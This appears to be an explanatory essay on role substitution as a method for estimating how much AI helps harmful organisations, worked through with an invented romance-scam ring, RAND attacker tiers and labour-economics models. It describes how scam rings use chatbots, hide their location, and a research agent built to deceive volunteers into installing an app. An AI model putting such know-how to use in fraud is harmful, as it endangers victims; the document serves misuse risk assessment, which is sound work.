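# Role substitution as a method for threat modelling AI uplift to organisations

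## What does it mean to ask which roles AI can fill?

Role substitution is a way of estimating how much artificial intelligence adds to the power of an organisation that means to do harm. The analyst lists the positions the organisation has to staff, works out which of them an AI system could fill, and then considers what the organisation could do with the people it has. Most published work on AI misuse uses the same vocabulary but focuses on whether a model lets more people carry out a single difficult task, such as a scientific step that few can manage.

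### Threat models, uplift and baselines

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, how they might do it, and what obstacles they face. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI developer's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, describes threat models more briefly as "the specific ways that models might pose threats". The threat actor is whoever might cause the harm, which may be one person, a gang, a company or a state. The choice of actor matters because an amateur and a government laboratory may want the same weapon but face different obstacles, so AI would help them in different ways.

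Uplift is the increase in what an actor can do with AI, compared with what it could do without it. In a hypothetical trial, forty people who have never worked on a car each try to change a set of brake pads. Twenty of them get the workshop manual and the internet, and ten succeed. The other twenty get the same things plus an AI assistant, and thirteen succeed. The uplift is three successes in twenty, not thirteen, because about ten people in the second group would have succeeded without AI. The group without AI is the baseline, and an uplift figure is hard to interpret without knowing what resources that group had.

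Baselines also change over time. Suppose that a year later free chatbots are so common that thirteen people in twenty succeed with the tools they already have, and a new assistant raises the number to sixteen. The uplift is still three people against the new baseline, but six against the old one. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes this problem and shows that companies had settled it in different ways by May 2025. Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools of 2021, and Amazon with other publicly available research and tools. Fixing the baseline to one year shows how much a series of small increases adds up to, but that baseline resembles the real world less as time passes. The brief leaves open which baseline is right and how much uplift counts as "significant".

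The "without AI" side is even more complicated for organisations because they can recruit somebody who has a skill they lack, whereas a lone amateur has to learn it or give up.

### From a task to a role

A task is a bounded piece of work with a checkable result. Translating a message into Spanish is a task, since a Spanish speaker can read the translation and judge it. A role is a position in an organisation that combines tasks with the judgment, coordination and responsibility that come with them. A translator in a fraud ring, for example, may also notice that a victim has begun to sound suspicious, warn the colleague who runs the conversation, remember what the invented suitor said about his daughter last week, and take the blame when a message goes wrong. An AI system that writes flawless Spanish can do the translation, but whether the ring still needs a translator depends on whether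 the AI system or someone else in the ring can take over these other duties.

Real fraud rings show the same gap. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) is a study of "romance-baiting", in which scammers court a victim by text message for weeks and then steer them towards a fake investment platform. It draws on interviews with 145 insiders, of whom 115 were low-level scammers (mostly survivors of trafficking) and 30 were more senior people such as team leaders and money launderers. In one division of about 300 staff in Myanmar, 87% handled first contact and trust-building, which follow scripts and playbooks. The other 13% handled management, laundering, technical work and the final extraction of money.

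From late 2024 the interviewers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders from this period reported using ChatGPT daily, routinely to polish the tone of messages, translate them, and draft replies from the chat history. AI could clearly do the translation task, since it let operators write to victims in languages from Arabic to Portuguese at what the researchers call native-level proficiency.

The answer was different for roles. No insider reported that AI had taken over the whole trust-building stage, let alone an entire scam. The main barrier they named was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. Even a well-designed test of translation would not have revealed this barrier.

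Gressel and colleagues then built an AI agent to do the trust-building. They could not simply connect a language model to a messaging app, because a model replies only when someone writes to it, answers at once and at length, and does not track the time between messages. They added software that restarted a conversation after a long silence, carried summaries from one day to the next, took the agent offline at night, and inserted delays and small typing errors. These additions account for much of the difference between the task of writing a good reply and the role of a chat operator.

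For seven days, 22 volunteers each chatted with a human partner and with the resulting agent, without knowing that either was an AI. At the end, 46% installed a harmless app at the agent's request, compared with 18% at the human partner's. The sample is small, and the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so the comparison with a practised fraudster is weak. The result is still decent evidence that by 2025 conversation quality no longer prevented AI from filling this role.

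### What AI can do to a role

"AI can do that job" may describe several quite different situations, and a role-based assessment has to keep them apart.

Most commonly, AI assists the person who holds the role. For example, a scam operator pastes a rough draft into ChatGPT, gets back a smoother one and sends it. The scam ring still employs as many operators as before, but each writes better.

AI can also let one person hold several roles. An operator who speaks only Mandarin and uses a model to write in Portuguese is also doing a translator's work. Insiders described a similar case to Gressel and colleagues, in which one operator in small pilots used a model to answer many victims at the same time, doing the work of several people in the same role. In both cases the organisation needs fewer people for a given amount of fraud, but the work is harder to supervise, since the Mandarin speaker,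 for example, can't tell whether the Portuguese is any good.

AI may instead do the work well enough that the organisation doesn't need to recruit anyone for the role, which is role substitution in the strict sense. The role may be one that people already filled or one that the organisation never managed to fill. Language is again the clearest example. A fraud ring that wanted victims in Brazil once had to find Portuguese speakers who were willing to commit fraud, or coerce some, but a ring with a good enough model may not need to.

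These distinctions matter partly because each recruit is a risk to a secret organisation as well as an expense, since people talk, defect, steal and lead the police to it. Karnofsky (2024) suggests in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that a government with a hidden weapons programme might find it easier and less risky to work with AI than to recruit top specialists. Gressel and colleagues list a similar incentive for fraud rings, because an operation with fewer people in compounds has less to lose in a raid. AI removes the risk attached to a position only if it replaces the person, since an operator who uses AI can still be arrested or become a witness. A study that measured only hours saved or messages improved could record the same gain whether AI assisted the operator or replaced them.

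However, using AI also creates some risk of exposure. Managers in the scam compounds told operators to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance, and most operators accessed ChatGPT through software that hid their location.

### Where the idea comes from

Role substitution is a way of reasoning that appears, under various names and often only partly developed, in AI safety frameworks, work on the concentration of power, and studies of organised crime and terrorism. It is not a standardised method and has no single founding text.

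*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) contains an early version of this question. It discusses tasks rather than roles, but its argument is about the staff an attacker needs. The report expected AI to lower the cost of attacks by completing tasks "that would ordinarily require human labor, intelligence and expertise". More actors could then carry out a given attack, carry it out more often, and aim it at targets that had not been worth the effort. Its main example was spear phishing, the sending of deceptive messages tailored to one recipient. An attacker has to choose a valuable target, research the target's contacts and write something plausible, all of which takes skilled labour. The report suggested that if part of that labour were automated, the attacker might not even need to speak the target's language.

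Holden Karnofsky gave the idea its best-known form in two 2024 papers. In September the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, published his primer on "if-then commitments", which are promises by AI developers to have certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain capability. His worked example was a future model that might act as a "virtual substitute for an expert adviser" on chemical and biological weapons. He argued that few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still also want to use one. An expert could perhaps guide a novice remotely by message, picture and video. If a model could play the expert's part, everyone with access to it would in effect have an adviser, and the number of people able to cause a catastrophe would grow.

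Each step can be challenged, and Karnofsky pointed out some of the weaknesses. Whether remote advice is enough for a novice was still being tested when he wrote. He also noted that tight controls on materials could block the attempt, however good the advice.

To settle the matter, he proposed an idealised uplift trial. Determined people with no relevant expertise but moderate funds and time (perhaps $50,000 and six months) would try to produce a weapon with a model's help, and a control group would try without it. Nobody could run such a trial, so he listed safer approximations. In one, a human expert plays the part of a future model over chat, while researchers record where the advice helps most. This design uses no AI and tests whether an adviser's role matters before anyone asks whether AI can fill it.

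In his December paper, Karnofsky considered a wider range of roles. He expanded the adviser to an adviser "or set of advisers", and included a separate threshold for state programmes with moderate resources that AI might raise to the level of a well-funded team of top experts. For AI research, he described a system able to do all the work of a leading company's main research teams at a similar cost. He imagined AI acting "as a remote worker would", able to write, plan, code and use the internet, but not to do work that relies on physical presence or personal relationships. That restriction is still a fairly good guide to which roles are candidates for substitution.

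These papers combine role-based and task-based reasoning. They treat the AI as an adviser and compare it with a hired expert, which is role-based, but the test they propose is task-based because it measures whether the novice completes the job. Safety frameworks have since adopted similar wording. Anthropic, for example, refers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit.

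Scholars of political power came to the question of roles differently, through rulers' dependence on other people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) observes that "even dictators rely on others" and describes the risk that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a ruler now needs.

In terrorism studies, the concern is manpower. In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian recall that extremist groups once needed printing presses, translators and dedicated media operations, and argue that AI lets smaller groups do work that used to take larger ones. But they caution that advanced operations also require trust, coordination, secrecy, money and experience, and that AI "does not replace organizational infrastructure". This is a problem for role substitution because trust between members is not a role, so an analyst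 could mark every role as filled and still have described a group that cannot act together.

Choosing the baseline is another difficulty, because criminals who lack a skill can often buy it as a service, especially in finance. Europol's *Decoding the EU's most threatening criminal networks* (2026) counts 731 such networks, with more than 400,000 members, and describes how they rely on specialised service providers. One trafficking victim told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of a fraudulent investment site, including source code, cost a little over $200. Where such a market exists, AI should be compared with a contractor at the going price, and the uplift may be small even if AI does the work perfectly.

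### Two questions about one model

Asking which tasks a model can do and asking which roles it can fill can lead to different assessments of the same model. In the romance-baiting rings, the hardest step is the last, when a senior specialist persuades the victim to hand over large sums. Insiders consistently called this stage too critical to leave to automation. An assessor who tested only that step, and found that the model did it badly, would report little uplift. If the assessor went through the staff list instead, they would find that about 260 of the division's 300 people did scripted conversation, which is the kind of work the experimental agent handled well.

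Who gains can also depend on which roles AI fills. A syndicate that already holds hundreds of coerced workers might save some money by using AI in their place and lose fewer people in raids. Three experienced fraudsters with no compound could gain a workforce they had no means of assembling, provided they could close the deals themselves and pay someone to launder the proceeds. If AI supplied only the skill of closing, the syndicate would gain more, because it already has victims lined up and needs more people who can close.

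Richard Ngo reaches a related conclusion in a talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, which proposes analysing the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs seeking power by illegitimate means. Ngo points out that biological weapons pose a different problem in the hands of terrorists than in the hands of a state, so different that the policy advice may reverse. Powerful models should be kept closed if the worry is terrorists. But a state will have such models whatever anyone publishes, so the threat from states may be a reason to release them for defence.

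## How is a role-based assessment carried out?

No published standard sets out a role-based assessment step by step, so the steps below are an illustrative reconstruction. The analyst chooses a reference organisation, lists its roles and the number of people in each, states what each role must deliver, and estimates how much of that work AI could do. The analyst then adds people to supervise the AI and looks for roles that nobody can fill remotely. Finally, the analyst works out how many people the organisation still needs and compares its cost and scale with those of the same organisation without AI.

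The running example is a fictional fraud operation of 40 people. All its figures are invented to show the arithmetic, but its heavy reliance on chat operators resembles the scam division that Gressel and colleagues described.

### Describing the organisation

The reference organisation is the group whose staffing the analyst starts from. It may be a real group or a typical one, but the analyst should choose it before looking at what AI can do. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues for defining the actor in advance in misuse testing generally, and compares this to medical researchers writing an analysis plan before a trial. Zhang read the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that some used labels such as "well-resourced" without explaining them, while others did not describe an actor. Two companies can then appear to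 measure the same risk when one has a student in mind and the other a funded laboratory.

Zhang proposes describing an actor by six attributes: technical skill with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A staff list mostly covers the first three. The analyst has to record the rest separately, because forty people with two years and their own premises can attempt things that forty people with a month and a few laptops cannot.

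The invented operation has 28 chat operators, 4 translators, 3 technicians, 2 finance staff, 2 managers and 1 leader. For each role, the analyst writes down a checkable result. A chat operator, for example, has to keep a certain number of conversations with victims going for weeks without arousing suspicion and pass the promising ones to a manager.

The standard for each role should be what the organisation needs, which may be well below what a good employee achieves. A fraud ring could accept errors in one in ten chat conversations, since it loses little from each and has plenty of others. The same error rate could be disqualifying in the finance role, where a failed transfer may lose the ring its money and attract the police.

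### Estimating coverage and supervision

Coverage is the share of a role's work that AI does at the required quality, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. One way to estimate it is to split the role into tasks and weight each by its share of working time. Suppose chat operators spend 70% of their time on routine messages, of which AI can handle 95%. They spend 20% keeping track of each victim and deciding what to do next, where AI can handle 75%, and the last 10% on suspicious victims and handovers, where it can handle 35%. Coverage is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.35, or 0.85.

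The percentages might come from trials, benchmarks, reports of actual use or expert opinion. A success rate on a test covers only the tasks tested, so it can't be used directly as a coverage figure for the whole role. For example, if routine messages take up 70% of an operator's day, an AI system's 95% pass rate on a test of those messages doesn't measure how well it would handle the other 30%.

A coverage of 0.85 also leaves 15% of the work to people, and the organisation needs fewer staff only if it can pool that work. If each victim will speak only to one familiar voice, or if difficult moments come at all hours, a few people cannot easily take over what remains of 28 people's work.

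Somebody also has to instruct the AI, check its work and step in when it fails. The number of supervisors needed is very uncertain. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the driverless-car company had about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43 vehicles. That ratio comes from a mature system built for one job and excludes the engineers and mechanics who keep the fleet running.

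General-purpose AI agents probably need closer attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that users often can't keep up when they watch agents in real time. Many users respond by checking less. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) settled for good-enough supervision of their software agents, skimming the output and taking passing tests as a sign that the code was correct. A fraud ring could do the same and employ very few supervisors, but more mistakes would get through, and the assessor would have to lower the coverage figures. The example's ratio of one supervisor for every ten roles replaced is a guess.

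Some roles depend on physical presence, a legal identity or personal trust. Karnofsky's picture of AI as a remote worker helps to identify them, because a role that no remote employee could hold should have a coverage near zero, however skilled the model is. In the example, the leader's coverage is 0 because the others obey a particular person, and the finance staff's is 0.2 because AI can keep the books but cannot be the person answerable for the money. An organisation may still manage without a permanent member in such a role. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines an online marketplace, launched in February 2026, where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks.

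### Computing the residual staff

The residual staff are the people an organisation still needs after AI has taken over what it can, including those who supervise the AI. If n is the headcount of a role and c its coverage, then

residual staff = Σ n(1 − c) + supervision

where Σ means adding up over all the roles. The example works out as follows.

| Role | People (n) | Coverage (c) | Work left, in people | Rounded up |
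|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with victims | 28 | 0.85 | 4.2 | 5 |
| Translation | 4 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Technical work | 3 | 0.70 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Finance | 2 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Management | 2 | 0.30 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Leadership | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Supervision of AI | none | n/a | 3.1 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | | 12.4 | 16 |

The six original roles still need 9.3 people. AI does the work of the other 30.7, and one supervisor for every ten people whose work AI does adds about 3.1, for a total of about 12.4. This total assumes that people can combine roles. For example, a technician might also check occasional translations. If nobody can hold two roles, the number for each role rounds up and the operation needs 16 people.

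The result depends heavily on the largest role, the chat operators. If coverage of conversation falls from 0.85 to 0.70, the work left in that role doubles from 4.2 people to 8.4, and the total rises from 12.4 to 16.2. At a coverage of 0.50, the total is 21.2. The finance role hardly affects the total because only two people hold it. Cutting its coverage from 0.2 to 0 raises the total only to 12.7. An analyst with limited time should therefore study the chat operators first.

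As in the romance-baiting rings, testing only the hardest step would miss most of the uplift. If that step is handling the proceeds, an assessor would find that AI does a fifth of that work and report little uplift, even though the operation now needs only about a third of its former staff. Even an AI system that could do all the finance work would lower the number of staff needed only from 12.4 to 10.9.

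But the count can also mislead because it treats staff as interchangeable. The ring may find ten chat operators more easily than one trustworthy person to handle its money, and without that person it earns nothing, however few other staff it needs. The analyst should therefore also look at which roles remain. Finance, management and leadership made up an eighth of the original operation but make up about a third of the residual staff.

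### Comparing cost and scale

Replacing people with AI saves an organisation money only if the AI costs less than the pay it saves. In the example, AI empties 30.7 positions and creates 3.1 supervisory ones. If everyone costs the same, the operation saves about 27.6 people's pay, so AI is worthwhile only when running it costs less, per person replaced, than 90% of what that person cost. If supervisors cost three times as much as the others, because they need more skill and the leader has to trust them, the limit falls to 70%. Where workers are coerced and cost very little, as in the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, AI can cost more than it saves despite high coverage.

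Some groups could not have hired the staff that AI replaces. To run the hypothetical operation without AI, a group of twelve would have to find 28 more willing criminals. Such a group might otherwise run a much smaller operation or none at all, so the staff's pay is the wrong measure of its uplift from AI.

The leader could also keep all 40 people and expand. Since about 12.4 people can now do what 40 did, 40 people could in principle do what took about 129. This works only if every role grows in proportion, including finance, where the larger operation would need about five people instead of 1.6. If the leader can't add to the two finance people already there, the operation can grow by only a quarter before finance becomes the bottleneck, the role whose absence stops the whole effort. The same coverage figures therefore imply a large saving in staff but only a modest increase in fraud, unless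 the ring can recruit for the roles that AI fills badly.

### Does AI move an actor up a tier?

Headcounts are easier to interpret against a scale of what groups of different sizes can do. For cyberattacks, the usual scale is the five operational capacity (OC) tiers defined in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024) on how AI companies could protect the learned parameters of their models from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definitions to the theft of the techniques behind the models.

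| Tier | Comparable staff and skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand | Hobbyist hacking |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major | Well-known criminal groups, industrial espionage |
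| OC4 | 100 people experienced in various professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, built over decades | Top priorities of the most capable states |

The tiers rank operations rather than organisations, and a state that can mount an OC5 operation also runs many smaller ones. Each tier includes the capacities of the tiers below it. RAND acknowledges that a single scale simplifies attackers who differ in several ways. The third tier, for instance, also includes insiders, who have far less money and expertise than a criminal group but already have access to the target.

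The tiers let an analyst ask whether AI enables an actor to mount an operation from the next tier up. For the theft of model weights, RAND's experts rated the feasibility of 38 attack methods at each tier. Eight were probably infeasible for the lowest three tiers but feasible for at least one of the top two, so a criminal group that moved up could gain several new methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts considered several other methods feasible even for amateurs, mainly because defenders make basic mistakes.

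What AI would have to supply depends on the tier. OC1 and OC2 both describe one person but differ in skill, time, money and equipment. A good AI assistant might close much of that gap without replacing anyone. Role substitution matters for moving from OC3 to OC4, which takes the labour of a hundred people instead of ten. With the coverage figures from the fraud example, ten people could do the work of about 32. With one supervisor for every ten roles replaced, they could do the work of a hundred only if AI covered every role completely. They would still lack legal protection and access to intercepted communications, which are part of the definition of OC4 but are not staff roles.

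Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate something close to this in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, using the RAND tiers to define the attacker and starting from a baseline with little or no help from AI. They then estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. In two pairs of models, they kept the tier constant and varied the size of the victim to see whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger and better-defended targets.

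In the models, more OC3 ransomware groups attacked small companies, but the number attacking large ones increased little. For OC4 attacks on infrastructure, the number of attackers rose more for large facilities, while successful attacks rose more for small ones. These results are estimates. Nine human experts supplied the figures for ransomware against small companies, and language models playing experts supplied the rest. The estimates treat the AI systems of autumn 2025 as the state of the art, though the team also modelled a more capable level. They are weak evidence about what attackers can do now, but they show that AI can increase the number of attacks without moving attackers to larger targets.

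The RAND tiers suit the fraud ring less well because it does not break into computers. Zhang offers a more general scale of organisations, adapted partly from a study of 254 cases in a terrorism database. Its levels are individuals or clusters of 2 to 4 people, informal groups of about 4 to 12, specialised groups of 12 to 30, structured organisations of 30 to 100, and larger institutions. The invented fraud ring starts as a structured organisation, and its residual staff of 12 to 16 would make a specialised group. With AI, a group one level down the scale could therefore produce what used to take a structured organisation.

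A small group that fills roles with AI agents would not necessarily gain a larger organisation's other strengths. Zhang separates the steps by structure as well as size, and a structured organisation has a central command that can sustain a campaign and recover from failure. A 14-person ring whose finance specialist is arrested may have nobody to take over, even if its AI agents keep sending messages.

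### How far to trust the result

Coverage is a judgment, though the formula can make it look like a measurement. The estimates that Murray and colleagues collected from experts suggest how unreliable such judgments can be. Each expert gave a best guess with a lowest and highest plausible value. Experts whose guesses were far from the others' had reason to give wider ranges, but the correlation between distance and width averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08. Another expert put a risk factor with AI at a third of its value without AI, apparently overlooking the baseline. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Estimates of the number of supervisors may therefore vary more than estimates of coverage, which has fixed limits as a probability does.

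The organisation chart is often a guess too. Murray and colleagues note that attackers publish nothing about their structure or operating costs. To chart even a single division, Gressel and colleagues needed floor plans drawn by trafficking victims and staffing figures confirmed by the division's own personnel department. Charts can also leave out work that a group buys in. Some ransomware groups buy stolen passwords from specialists, so an analyst who counts only the group's members will miss an essential role.

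A more basic difficulty is that a group founded with AI may not resemble the old organisation with some positions left empty. Instead of separate translators and chat operators, it might have one engineer who runs hundreds of conversations through software, hires strangers for errands and needs skills that no one in the original organisation had. The formula would then count the remaining parts of jobs that no longer exist and miss the new jobs. Murray and colleagues face a similar problem with entirely new kinds of attack, which they leave out because there is no baseline for measuring change.

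Using ranges helps with the first of these problems. For the invented operation, a cautious analyst might put coverage at 0.60 for conversation, 0.85 for translation, 0.40 for technical work, 0.10 for management and 0 for finance and leadership, with one supervisor for every five roles replaced. This gives a residual staff of about 23. A more confident analyst might choose 0.95 for conversation, 0.98 for translation, 0.85 for technical work, 0.50 for management, 0.40 for finance and 0 for leadership, with one supervisor for every twenty roles replaced, which gives about 7. The whole range supports the claim that AI lets the ring operate with many fewer people, but only part of it supports the claim that ten people could run it.

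The analyst should not treat the figures in such a range as independent, because a model that performs worse than expected as a chat operator will probably do so as a technician too. To account for this, Murray and colleagues run a simulation many times and take all the values in each run from a single expert, so that an optimist's figures are used together. Errors can also build up when one AI-filled role passes its work to another, and adding up the roles separately does not account for this.

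When analysts are unsure how an organisation divides its roles, they can compare several reference organisations. For example, another 40-person fraud ring that pursues a few wealthy victims might have 12 chat operators, 4 translators, 6 technicians, 10 finance staff, 7 managers and 1 leader. With the original coverage figures and one supervisor for every ten roles replaced, it needs about 20 people, compared with 12.4 for the first ring. The AI is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the two rings divide their work. An analyst who does not know which ring is more realistic should report both results. Adding a small group designed around AI from the start gives at least a rough check on the assumption that criminals will keep their old organisation chart.

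## Why can task-based and role-based assessments disagree?

Task-based and role-based assessments often disagree, even though roles consist of tasks and organisations consist of roles, because the results depend on how much those parts depend on one another. AI that does half the tasks does half the work if the tasks simply add up, but AI that does nearly all of them may be worth little if one failed task ruins the others. Labour economists met this problem before threat modellers did, when they tried to estimate how many ordinary jobs computers could take over.

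### Two forecasts for the same jobs

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, which might happen within "perhaps a decade or two". With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the official descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled an occupation automatable only if computers could do all of its tasks. They then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine ratings in a US government database, such as how much persuasion, originality or finger dexterity a job requires. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation, and anything above 70% counted as high risk. The model reproduced the labels well, which shows that the labels were consistent with the ratings, but they could still be wrong.

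Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, estimated that 9% of jobs were at high risk of automation, both in the US and on average across 21 countries. They used Frey and Osborne's scores rather than reassessing what computers could do. They then used a survey to work out how those scores related to the tasks individual workers did, and gave each worker a new score.

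The two figures differ mainly because Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same score. They gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% risk of automation, but Arntz and colleagues point out that only 24% of these clerks do their job without any group work or face-to-face contact, which were hard to automate. Shop assistants were given a 92% risk, though only 4% work without either. Once differences between workers were taken into account, most workers' scores moved towards the middle and fell below the 70% threshold for high risk. Part of this shift is probably a by-product of the method, since predictions from a regression usually vary less than the scores that went into it. Even a drop from 75% to 65% takes a worker out of the high-risk group.

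Economists call the second approach task-based, but it considers everything a worker does. It is therefore closer to splitting a role into tasks and estimating how much of the role AI can cover, and has little in common with a misuse test of one hard step. Looking at whole jobs gave the more alarming result here, as it did for the romance-baiting rings, but it may not always do so.

Neither team tried to predict how many jobs would disappear, so employment figures are only a rough test of their work. *What Happened to Jobs at High Risk of Automation*, a 2021 OECD study, found that employment had grown over the previous decade in all 21 countries it covered, but by only 6% in high-risk jobs, compared with 18% in low-risk ones. For the US, *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen*, a 2022 critique by the think tank ITIF, reports a correlation of only 0.26 between Frey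 and Osborne's scores and job losses. The number of insurance underwriters, who had the highest risk score, grew by 16.4% between 2013 and 2021.

More recent figures fit the forecast slightly better. Kristen Broady of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago compared employment in 73 occupations in 2019 and 2024. It fell by an average of 2.6% in the high-risk group and 6.3% in the moderate group, and rose by 1.9% in the low-risk group. The number of telemarketers, whom Frey and Osborne had rated at 99%, fell by half, but the number of fashion and other models, rated at 98%, more than doubled. The 73 occupations came from a study on a different subject, so these averages may not hold for the whole economy. Overall, the scores were somewhat useful for ranking jobs but of very little use for estimating how many people employers would do without.

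Frey and Osborne noted that firms may adopt labour-saving inventions only where labour is scarce or expensive, so a technology that can do a job may not change hiring. The scam compounds, with their trafficked workers, are an extreme case of cheap labour. Frey and Osborne's list of what computers could not do is also out of date. They expected persuasion to resist automation, so an assessor who relied on their list would have wrongly ruled out automating the chat operators' work. Ten years later, they considered remote jobs more likely to be automated and expected in-person communication to gain value, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets, say Oxford experts*.

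### When one failure spoils the rest

Both forecasts treat a job as a collection of parts, some easier to automate than others. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, models production in which a mistake at any step can ruin the product. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold.

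Kremer gives each task a quality q, the share of the product's value that survives that task on average. A q of 0.95 might mean that a worker does the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise makes the product worthless, or that the worker always costs it 5% of its value. Leaving aside capital and the size of the firm, output is proportional to the product of all the qualities:

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

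Small failure rates therefore compound. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time, all of them succeed only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, all of them succeed about 82% of the time.

| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

An AI system that scores 95% on a test of individual steps may therefore be a poor choice for running a long operation alone. But the table assumes that failures are independent and can't be corrected. If a model's failures cluster, so that it tends to get either everything right or many things wrong, more than 36% of the 20-step runs will succeed. Second attempts help even more, if the operation allows them. If somebody notices every failure and can repeat the step once, with the same chance of success, the success rate per step rises from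 95% to 99.75%, and the whole run succeeds about 95% of the time.

A step's position also matters. In a version of the model where workers can spot defects between stages, Kremer shows that the most reliable workers end up at the later stages, because a mistake there destroys more finished work. He gives the example of Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he added the face and hands. The scam compounds likewise kept their senior specialists for the final stage, where a mistake would waste weeks of work.

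In the model, quantity also cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs do not add up to one good one. This is true of only some roles, so Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, adds a second kind of job, in which two mediocre workers provide the same effective labour as one excellent worker. Scripted chat is probably close to this "foolproof" kind, and moving the proceeds is closer to the O-ring kind. The residual-staff formula, which adds up the work left in each role, therefore suits the chat operators much better than the finance staff.

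### What becomes of the remaining work

The part of a job that AI does not speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get. Suppose a job takes 100 hours and AI does 90% of it ten times as fast. The AI's part now takes 9 hours and the rest still takes 10, so the job takes 19 hours and the overall speed-up is about 5.3 times. Even if the AI's part took no time at all, the speed-up could not exceed ten times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Supervision reduces the speed-up further. Five hours of checking would lower it from 5.3 to about 4.2 times.

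Some of the remaining time may also be spent waiting. A romance scam takes weeks largely because the victim's trust takes weeks to build. In such cases AI lets the ring court more victims at once, but each fraud takes as long as before.

However, the remaining human work may get better. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's model to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. If the qualities of the tasks multiply, this makes the whole product more valuable, and the worker's income can rise even though machines do more of the job. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that measures of AI exposure that average over tasks will overstate how many workers AI displaces.

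The same reasoning suggests that AI could make a harmful organisation more dangerous without replacing anyone. If AI handled the reports and routine messages, a fraud ring's best closer could spend the whole day on victims who are about to pay. The ring would also depend on that person more than before.

Whether the fraud ring would keep its other closers depends on how much work there is for them. Gans makes this point about lawyers in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. If AI takes over nine-tenths of their work, they might each serve more clients and serve them better, or there might be fewer lawyers. Lower prices could attract enough new clients to keep them all busy, but this isn't guaranteed. For a fraud ring, promising victims take the place of clients, and AI may itself increase their number.

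The order of tasks also affects how much AI can do. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps and assumes that a person must check the output of any AI step that stands alone. If AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last. For example, a data scientist might let AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft the report, then check only the report. It can make sense to give AI a step that a person does better, because using the person would break the chain and add another check.

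Two organisations with identical coverage can need very different amounts of supervision. Suppose AI can do 16 of the 20 steps in a process. If the four human steps come at the end, AI can do its 16 steps in one chain, with one check. If the human steps are spread evenly, the AI's work splits into five chains, each with its own check.

Long chains of AI steps are worthwhile only when AI is reliable. If AI gets each step right 95% of the time, a 16-step chain succeeds 44% of the time, compared with 85% if it gets each step right 99% of the time. Demirer and colleagues show that a firm may therefore gain little from better AI for a while, then reorganise abruptly once long chains become worthwhile. An assessor who extrapolates from steady past gains could miss such a jump.

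Their data on legitimate occupations and business processes fit the model. AI was more likely to do a given type of step when it also did the neighbouring steps, and it did a smaller share of the work in processes where the steps suited to it were scattered. The evidence is correlational. For occupations, a language model had to supply the order of the tasks, though process descriptions written by practitioners gave consistent results.

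### Errors in both directions

Suppose a role has 20 tasks and AI does 19 of them well. A task-based assessment would show 95%, but if the last task is to collect a package or vouch for a newcomer, the organisation still has to find someone for the role. AI would save many hours of work without reducing the number of people needed, unless several people hold the same role and fewer of them could handle the remaining tasks.

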